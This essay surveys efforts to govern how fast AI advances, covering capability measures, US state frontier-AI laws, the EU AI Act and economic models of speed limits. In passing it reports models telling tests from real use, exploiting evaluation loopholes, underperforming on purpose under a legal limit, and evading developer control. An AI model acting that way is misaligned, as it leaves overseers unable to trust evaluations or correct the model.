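# Institutions for governing the pace of AI

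## What it means to govern the pace of AI

Governing the pace of AI means using laws or public institutions to influence how fast artificial intelligence advances or how fast people adopt it. Most AI law has other aims, such as preventing discrimination or making companies disclose risks. Speed became a subject of its own in 2026, partly because one of the leading developers asked for a limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

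"Pace" has two meanings in this debate. *Capability pace* is how fast the most capable models improve. *Adoption pace* is how fast people and organisations take AI into work and daily life. The two can change separately. If every developer stopped training models tomorrow, hospitals and law firms would probably still spend years finding uses for the ones they already have. Adoption also varies enormously between places, even when the technology is the same. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, estimates that at least 700 million people used the leading systems weekly. In some countries over half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably under 10%.

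Limits that no legislature set also slow the adoption of AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 600 scientists. Nearly half used AI every day, and they reported saving almost seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because AI had sped up generating ideas more than testing them. The pace of capability gains, by contrast, depends on a handful of companies, so a regulator could plausibly govern it, and most of the 2026 proposals try to do so.

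### Pacing, pausing and ordinary safety rules

Pacing means deliberately limiting the rate of AI progress without stopping it. A pause halts a defined kind of AI development, either temporarily or indefinitely. The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers would have learned little about dangerous models by studying them. Amodei now thinks current models are worth studying and wants time to do so without halting training.

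The distinction between slowing and pausing AI development is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A rule that makes a company wait three months before each new training run imposes a series of short pauses, and how much it slows progress over a year depends on what the company gets done while it waits.

Ordinary safety rules differ from both because they set a standard that each product has to meet. A car that passes its crash tests can go on sale, and its maker may release a faster one the next month. A pace rule covers the step from one product to the next, even when each would pass on its own. Safety rules can still slow development as a side effect if passing takes long enough, and Amodei's definition of pacing relies on this effect. Under his definition, companies take adequate time to safeguard a model, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. How fast companies can move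 then depends on how long the safety work takes. If AI made that work much quicker, such a limit might hardly slow them.

### Measuring capability pace

The simplest measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A regulator can estimate it before the model exists, and the chips and electricity leave traces. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. But compute is an input, and Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power to work out an answer. A limit on initial training alone would not restrict those techniques.

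Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, measure more directly what a model can do, but once the best models answer nearly every problem correctly, the scores no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built the Epoch Capabilities Index to address this problem. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, the index combines at least four benchmark scores per model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks. Results from models that took the same tests show how hard each test is, which makes it possible to place models that took different tests on one scale, much as exam boards compare pupils who sat different papers.

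By this measure, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI found a rate of 6 points a year for models without that ability. Epoch reported a record of 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in its newsletter of 11 November 2026.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described the index as a graph that "tries to represent all of AI progress". It is probably the best single number available, but a regulator would still have trouble using it because its units have no absolute meaning. According to Globaia, which republishes the index as a chart, the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. A difference of 14 points is 70% of the gap between those two models, and does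 not mean that one model is 14% more capable or 14% more dangerous than another.

The scores also change as Epoch refits the whole index to include new models and tests, and two of its tables give Gemini 3 Pro 153.1 and 154.0. The error ranges are wider than that difference. For Claude Fable 5, the record holder of June 2026, the 90% range runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is more than five months of progress at the current rate. An agency that allowed a gain of 7 points a year often could not tell from a single release whether a company had broken the rule.

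An index of this kind does not measure whether a model is safe, and it leaves out models that companies do not release. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer facing a legal limit would also have a reason to let its models underperform on the tests.

The third measure is how close AI is to automating AI research. It matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. If this process takes hold, today's rate of progress is a poor guide to next year's. Experts disagree about how seriously to take it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on a workshop it hosted in July 2025, describes views ranging from expecting a rapid acceleration that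 humans might struggle to control to expecting a mundane extension of existing software tools.

The pace of AI is hard to govern partly because things that are easy to count, such as the share of a laboratory's code that AI writes, are poor measures of speed. If AI does a fraction *s* of the research work instantly, and people do the rest one step after another at their old speed, the whole process runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 80% makes it five times as fast, and automating the last few per cent adds more speed than automating all the rest. AI can therefore write most of a company's code while the company's research goes only somewhat faster.

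A more useful proxy is the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Because the time horizon grows exponentially, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes its natural logarithm, so that growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line and a change in the rate appears as a bend.

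### Is progress speeding up?

AI progress has already sped up once, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that its capabilities index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Growth in METR's time horizon accelerated less. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40% acceleration in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward.

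The current dispute is over whether AI progress has accelerated a second time. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own work, though some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved. The news site Decrypt, covering the report that month, added that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

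On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's gains and faster releases (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as saying that the self-improvement loop runs on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

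These two positions conflict less than they appear to. Labs can release models more often without improving them faster. AI could also do a growing share of the research while the overall rate of progress stays flat, if the remaining problems are getting harder. And DeepMind may be a poor guide to its rivals. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (August 2026) described a laboratory that had trouble shipping models, and quoted an engineer there on a "big internal debacle".

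The public scores weakly support Amodei. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, the strongest models of July scored just below it, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. That is a gain of 11.5 points in five months, compared with about 6 on the trend since 2024. A speed-up that began inside the companies over the summer could well have reached public models a few months later and produced this gain, but so could one unusually large training run. The comparison is also weak evidence because it uses only two scores, each uncertain by about three points, from different versions of the index. AI capabilities have probably been improving faster since the summer. Whether self-improvement is the reason matters most for what happens next, and it is still unknown.

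### Model cycles and legislative time

Even at its earlier pace, AI developed too fast for legislatures. Between December 2025 and June 2026, a new model took first place on Epoch's index every four to eight weeks. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and the drafters had to add rules for general-purpose models, which they had not foreseen in their original scheme.

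Laws change in steps that take years, while technology keeps moving. Scholars of technology call this the pacing problem. A related, older problem is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge. Early on, nobody can foresee a technology's harms well enough to regulate them, and by the time the harms are clear, the technology is too entrenched to change easily. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may not act until after the harm has occurred.

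The European study *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how specialists see the chances of success. It used a Policy Delphi, a survey in rounds designed to bring out disagreements among experts rather than press them towards a consensus. The researchers invited 203 people in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. In total, 29 people took part, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and NGOs.

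On a five-point scale, 81% of the panel thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and 86% found that undesirable. Asked whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models within a few years, 82% chose "unlikely" or "neutral", although 48% thought such restrictions desirable. The panel was tiny (81% is 18 people), with two respondents from industry in the first round and one in the second. Its answers reflect what people close to European policy expected just before reasoning models appeared. One respondent rejected the premise that regulation needs to keep up with new technologies, arguing that it sets out the values they have to align with.

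Most of the panel favoured keeping regulation up to date by making the law quicker. About 84% rated resources for enforcement as important, and 78% said the same of amending the rules through delegated acts, which the Commission can adopt without a whole new law. Governing the pace of AI would instead slow the technology so that the law can keep up. The argument for this is that democratic law is partly slow by design, to allow time for consultation, and Amodei lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of slower progress. The argument against it is that delay harms people. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

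### Why each company can slow only itself

A developer that thinks AI progress is too fast can slow down, but its rivals may not. *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 statement that Clark reprinted, says that companies and countries are each under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

A small game shows the structure. Two companies, A and B, each choose to slow down or race. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

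| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each, when both could have had 3 by slowing. Neither company has misjudged anything, but each controls only its own choice and would need control over the other's to do better. This is a collective action problem, and a public body could solve it by changing the payoffs. Any penalty for racing greater than 1 point makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does.

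The result depends on the payoffs, though. Suppose both companies fear a catastrophe enough to prefer slowing together to winning alone, so that mutual slowing is worth 4 and racing alone 3. A now wants to do whatever B does. If A believes that B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 1 + 3*p* on average and racing 2 + *p*, so A slows once *p* is above one half. The companies then need a believable way to check on each other rather than a penalty, and outside evaluators with access to each company might be enough. Much of the disagreement about whether pledges can work is about which of these two games the companies are in. The Delphi panel seemed to expect the first, since 80% disagreed that EU policy should keep relying on industry self-regulation.

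Real races also have more than two competitors. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, about what the best American models had reached four or five months earlier. A penalty that applies only to American companies would leave Moonshot free to close the gap.

Four questions therefore apply to any proposal for limiting the pace of AI, and to any older institution offered as its model. The first is what it limits. Computing power, time between models, measured capability and the spread of a product are different quantities, and a company that hits a limit on one may push harder on another. The second is who decides, and whether they answer to voters, to an industry or to the company itself. The third is what evidence they act on, given that the best available index can be off by months. The fourth is who can call a halt. Someone must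 be able to stop a developer that goes over the limit, and someone else, perhaps a court or a legislature, must be able to stop the body that sets it.

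## State and sector laws, and what they leave alone

No American law yet limits the pace of AI. Three state statutes on companies that train the most capable models come closest, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three follow the same template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

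### The three frontier laws

California's statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work from initial training to later refinement. Computing power that a finished model uses to reason for longer doesn't count, though part of the recent gains in capability comes from it.

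Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys over $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Much of this made existing practice mandatory. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, when most risk management was still voluntary.

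A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is about 17 hours of revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold.

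New York's law started out stronger. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred companies from releasing any frontier model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* puts the maximum fines in the original bill at $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Legislators replaced the law's entire text in early 2026, before it took effect. The new text, from the New York State Senate (2026), contains no such prohibition and cuts the fines by 90%.

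The amended RAISE Act is mostly California's law with a shorter reporting deadline, a register of developers, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that the developers pay for. New York left out California's whistleblower protections (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The new office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

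The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the audit covers whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

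| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who gets the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
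| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |

### Could these laws delay a training run?

None of the three laws lets an official forbid, postpone or stop a training run. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and neither statute lets the office reject a complete one because the model is dangerous. The main penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and it applies only to work in that state. A future legislature could turn the rule into a licensing system by making registration depend on a safety test.

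The laws restrict a developer's internal use of its models even less. All three statutes define deployment as giving a third party access, so a company can use a new model internally for as long as it likes before the release rules apply. This is a large gap for anyone worried about capability pace, since recursive self-improvement would begin with a company's use of its own models. The laws do require the company's framework to cover how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", and they also require the quarterly summaries. A body that governed capability pace would want those summaries, but the company writes them, and they deal with catastrophic risk rather than speed.

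The strongest indirect limit on pace is a company's duty to follow its own framework. If a company promises to halt training at some level of capability until certain safeguards are ready, breaking that promise violates the law. But the company can change its framework and has 30 days afterward to publish the new version with a justification, so it could apparently drop the promise, start the training run and explain why a month later. It could also break the promise and pay the fine, which is small next to the cost of training a frontier model.

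Otherwise the laws slow developers mainly by adding work. Risk assessments take time, but developers can publish the summary on the same day they release the model, and auditors check a company's conduct after the fact. Incident reports might lead politicians to act, but a sudden jump in capability, such as a model that doubles its developer's rate of research, isn't an incident under any of the three laws. A critical safety incident requires that someone was hurt, that a catastrophic risk caused harm, or that a model deceived its developer in a way that made catastrophe materially more likely.

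Even updating the definitions takes a new law. California's Department of Technology must review them every year but can only recommend changes to the Legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a foundation model. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that legislators removed this power, along with a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030.

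New York is considering going further. In September 2026, Governor Hochul suggested that the state might need an AI "kill switch" (Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*). The Albany reporter Dan Clark (2026), in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*, described a new bill that would build on the RAISE Act's safeguards. In November, *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin (2026)) reported that the state's research centre would test models itself instead of relying on companies' results. Independent tests would improve the evidence whatever else the state does. A kill switch's effect on how fast capabilities advance would depend on who can use it and whether it covers unreleased models.

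The European Commission has stronger powers than any US state. Under the AI Act's timetable, it could start enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the systemic-risk threshold or learning that they will, so it may hear about a model before training ends. But its strongest power is over sales. The Act's definition of general-purpose models leaves out those used only for research, development or prototyping before release. If the Commission kept a model out of Europe, the developer could still use it in California to build the next one. No official could order the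 developer to wait, though losing European customers would cost it money and might slow it down.

### Laws on particular uses

Most state AI laws have nothing to do with frontier models. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. Many of them govern one use of AI in one field.

New York City's hiring law has been in force long enough to show how such laws work. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, which suggests that even a regulator that knows its field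 can miss most violations.

Other laws ban specific uses of AI outright. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering AI as a therapist, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. In November 2026 New York banned AI chatbot toys (Wilson 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*).

These laws can slow adoption in their own fields, but they have little effect on how fast AI capabilities advance. A bias audit might delay a recruitment tool for months without affecting work on the underlying model, which the developer may replace twice in that time. Rules on data centres could be an exception because they affect the supply of computing power, although a company that can't build in New York can build in another state, such as Texas. New York's legislature passed a data centre bill in 2026, and in *New York still needs more AI regulation*,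 Gonzalez (2026) urged Governor Hochul to sign it.

### The fight over preemption

Nearly all American AI law comes from the states, so its opponents have focused on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. Republican leaders then tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill.

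In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that seeks to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, as IAPP reported. A president can't void a state law by order, so this one relies on pressure and the courts. Governor Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act about a week later, and in February 2026 she announced the office that would enforce it (National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026)).

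The administration wants a single federal law to replace the patchwork of state ones, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That position makes sense for a small company that sells hiring software in thirty states, each with its own definition of a biased tool. It is much less convincing for the frontier laws, which are nearly identical and put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

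The developers disagree with their trade groups. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The Daily Herald, a local newspaper, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 in Illinois.

Defenders of state laws say that Congress has had years to write a federal standard, and that preemption without one would leave no rules. Each of the three frontier laws already lets its state agency accept an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents, so that a company need only follow the federal rule. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

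States also preempt local rules. California bars its cities and counties from making new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Towns in these states therefore can't pass their own ordinances on these subjects, as some American cities did on DNA research in the 1970s.

By December 2026 Congress had not overridden the states' laws. None of the three main federal bills on frontier AI would displace stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article that month in the newsletter Transformer. Whether the state laws survive matters less for the pace of AI capabilities than what replaces them. Removing them would reduce transparency somewhat, but it wouldn't make developers any harder to slow down, because the states have no power to do that now. A state that created such a power would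 struggle to use it, since a developer could train its models elsewhere. New York could threaten to close its market, as the European Commission can, but its market is smaller.

### The case for regulating uses

There is a good argument for regulating uses of AI and leaving the pace of capabilities alone. People get hurt when someone uses AI to, for example, reject job applicants or advise a suicidal teenager. An employment regulator knows what unlawful discrimination looks like and can find the employer responsible. Slowing development of the underlying models would also delay uses that nobody objects to, including medical ones. The Daily Herald reported that Daniel Didech, a sponsor of SB 315, made a similar point at the signing, saying that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel with safeguards rather than bans.

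States can also experiment, and the history of the audit requirement suggests that this works. Legislators dropped audits from the Californian and New York bills (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois then passed an audit requirement and set a date that gives auditors about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). If the audits turn out to be useless, only one state will have made the mistake, whereas a national agency would have had to decide on them without evidence from a state trial.

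In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that society has time. They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations have to rebuild their work around a new technology before they gain much from it. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, since owners first had to redesign the buildings. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, partly because those fields already have regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting who may develop powerful AI, since this would concentrate it in a few companies and make society more fragile. They would rather build resilience, the ability to absorb harms and recover from them.

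The evidence on adoption is mixed. Bengio and colleagues find that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates the change. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That figure is now old. In 2026, scientists reported to Codreanu and colleagues that AI saved them about a sixth of a normal working week, though scientists are probably unusually quick to adopt it. Adoption still seems slow in much of the economy, but that is a less safe assumption than it was in 2025.

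In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney gives a different reason for caution about fixed limits. Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, thinks it's "surprisingly hard" to know which technical red lines are worth enforcing today. A few years ago, for example, safety researchers wanted models to learn from alignment research during training. Many now want to exclude that research because it can teach models to evade the safeguards it describes. A law that required including it would now do harm.

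Watney therefore wants institutions that can learn and change course, such as a well-funded federal centre for testing AI, at about $84 million a year, and an accident investigator like the one for air crashes. Watney expects that institutions will have to change in a few years instead of a decade, and wants to be ready to support measures that would seem radical now, so this isn't really a defence of the present patchwork. A body with the power to limit the pace of capability gains, but with no fixed limit in its statute, could fit these aims.

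The main objection to relying on sector rules is that no sector regulator sees the total rate of change. Suppose AI eliminates 3% of insurance jobs in one year. The insurance regulator might reasonably expect the displaced workers to find other office work. If the regulators of banking, law and publishing see similar losses and expect the same, all of them will be wrong, even though none has misread its own sector. The problem gets worse as adoption speeds up, because more sectors change at once.

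In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. States would learn about each other's incidents but not about effects on jobs, and no one would gain the power to act on the combined effects across states.

Sector rules also don't cover AI research. It's probably the field that has adopted AI fastest, since developers get the newest models first and need nobody's permission to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor's slow adopters, such as hospitals, have regulators who can tell them to wait, but no regulator can tell an AI company to wait before it hands more of its research to its own models.

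## The economic argument for a speed limit

Whether anyone should be able to make an AI company wait is partly an economic question. Slowing a useful technology deprives people of its benefits during the delay, so a limit has to provide something more valuable. In several economic models, that benefit is information, which can make it worthwhile to go slowly at first when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is and its spread is hard to undo.

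In *Technology Speed Limits*, MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make the most direct case for a speed limit. They ask how a regulator should control a firm that knows more than the regulator about a risky technology and cares less about the harm. Their answer is a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator revises as it learns.

### Learning by doing and by waiting

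In the model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology. Scale can mean how far the firm has developed the technology or how widely people use it, so the argument applies to the pace of both capabilities and adoption. The technology is either good or bad for society, and at the start nobody knows which. The benefit or harm grows with scale.

People learn about a new technology's effects in two ways. One is learning by doing, which requires many users, because a hundred million people will try things that a company's testers never thought of. The other is learning by waiting, because some effects take time to appear. If chatbots harm children's education, the damage might take years to show up in exam results, however many children use them. Some side effects appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time, so discovering them requires both. Learning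 by doing risks spreading something harmful, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

In the model, learning by doing is risky because scale can never shrink. This assumption is too strict for AI in some respects, since a company can withdraw a product. But it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, or make its competitors forget a method.

The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

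### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from the paper. A technology has an 80% chance of being good, in which case it's worth 10 a year to society at full scale. Otherwise it's bad and costs society 60 a year. The technology runs for two years, nobody can reduce its scale, and running it at any scale for one year reveals whether it's good or bad.

Going to full scale at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 a year on average, or −8 over the two years, so society would be better off without the technology. Suppose instead that the firm starts at 10% and expands only if the technology turns out to be good. The first year is worth a tenth of −4, or −0.4. In the second year, society gains 10 with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 it is stuck with a tenth of the harm, or 6. The total is −0.4 + 8 − 1.2 = 6.4.

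A firm that bears a quarter of the harm loses only 15 a year if the technology is bad. Starting at full scale is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 a year to the firm, or 10 in total. Starting at 10% is worth 0.5 + 8 − 0.3 = 8.2 in total. The firm therefore starts at full scale, and society loses 8.

A cap of 10% in the first year solves the problem. The regulator could remove the cap in the second year, because the firm would lose money by expanding a technology it knew to be bad. But a cap that stayed at 10% for both years would be worth −0.8, which is worse than a ban, because society would take the risk of learning whether the technology is good and then be unable to expand it if it was. A speed limit therefore needs someone who can raise it once the first year's results are known.

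Even without a cap, the firm would choose to start small if it had to pay for more than a third of the harm. But this is hard to rely on, because a company can't pay for damage larger than everything it owns.

The example also shows why uncertainty isn't a reason to do nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, reaches a similar result for a single firm. Greater uncertainty makes it more valuable to delay a deployment the firm can't undo, but it can also make a small pilot more valuable.

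### The two theorems

Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator sets the limit at the path it would choose for scaling up the technology if it ran the firm itself, using only the information it has. The firm may go slower but not faster, and it pays no tax while it stays within the limit.

The first theorem is that no other rule, including a tax, gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the adaptive speed limit. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how much of the harm the firm ignores. A rule's worst case is the outcome under whichever combination of the firm's knowledge and preferences is worst for society.

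The proof has two parts. First, no rule can guarantee more than the regulator's own plan would achieve, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Second, the speed limit always achieves at least that much. A firm that moves as fast as the limit allows is following the regulator's plan. If it goes slower, it must have a reason, such as private evidence of danger. Because the firm is more willing to gamble than society, any risk that makes it slow down is one society would also want to avoid, so the firm's extra knowledge can only improve the outcome.

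This is also why the cap comes without a tax. In the two economists' earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the firm responds as much as possible to bad news while it's below the cap, because no tax distorts its choice. Once it reaches the cap, it can't go any further, even if the news is good.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to the rule. A policy can look good in advance and become unattractive once the firm has acted, much as a central bank can be tempted to break a promise of low inflation. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. Other rules can match the guarantee by adding payments below the limit, but at some point the regulator would do better to smooth those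 payments out. So a legislature wouldn't have to bind the regulator to the adaptive limit in advance. The theorem assumes that the regulator keeps wanting what is best for society, so it doesn't cover a regulator swayed by lobbying.

Slowing down can also give people time to make a technology safer, for instance through safety research. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave this out of their main model, but they write that the same kind of rule remains best if a bad technology can become good over time.

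If the regulator knows little and learns slowly, its own plan will be poor, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than that plan. The theory also doesn't imply that the limit should be tight. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful models did no significant harm and people learned a lot from them. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

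### How fast should each sector adopt?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how quickly an economy adopts a new technology. The economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If this happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

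In this model, society learns only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and usually to speed up as the evidence improves.

Acemoglu and Lensman consider a case with a 20% chance of a disaster. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. It would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that had adopted the new technology would be unable to switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

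There are two reasons for the counterintuitive result that a better technology should spread more slowly. First, the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Second, when benefits grow quickly, most of their value lies far in the future, so a delay now loses only a small part of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption, although it should still be gradual.

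Left alone, firms adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the damage to everyone else. A tax on using it can correct this if the government sets a separate rate for each sector. The right rate is the yearly chance of a disaster, multiplied by the chance of being stuck with the technology and by the discounted value of the damage the firm ignores.

With their numbers, this formula gives results that are very sensitive to how fast the new technology improves. Suppose a disaster in a sector would do damage worth four times the sector's output, and firms would bear half of that. The tax in the first year would be about 71% of output if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and 500%, which amounts to a ban, if it improves by 3.8%. The tax is so much higher in the second case because 3.8% is very close to the model's 4% discount rate. Given this sensitivity, 40 or 60 years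 shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

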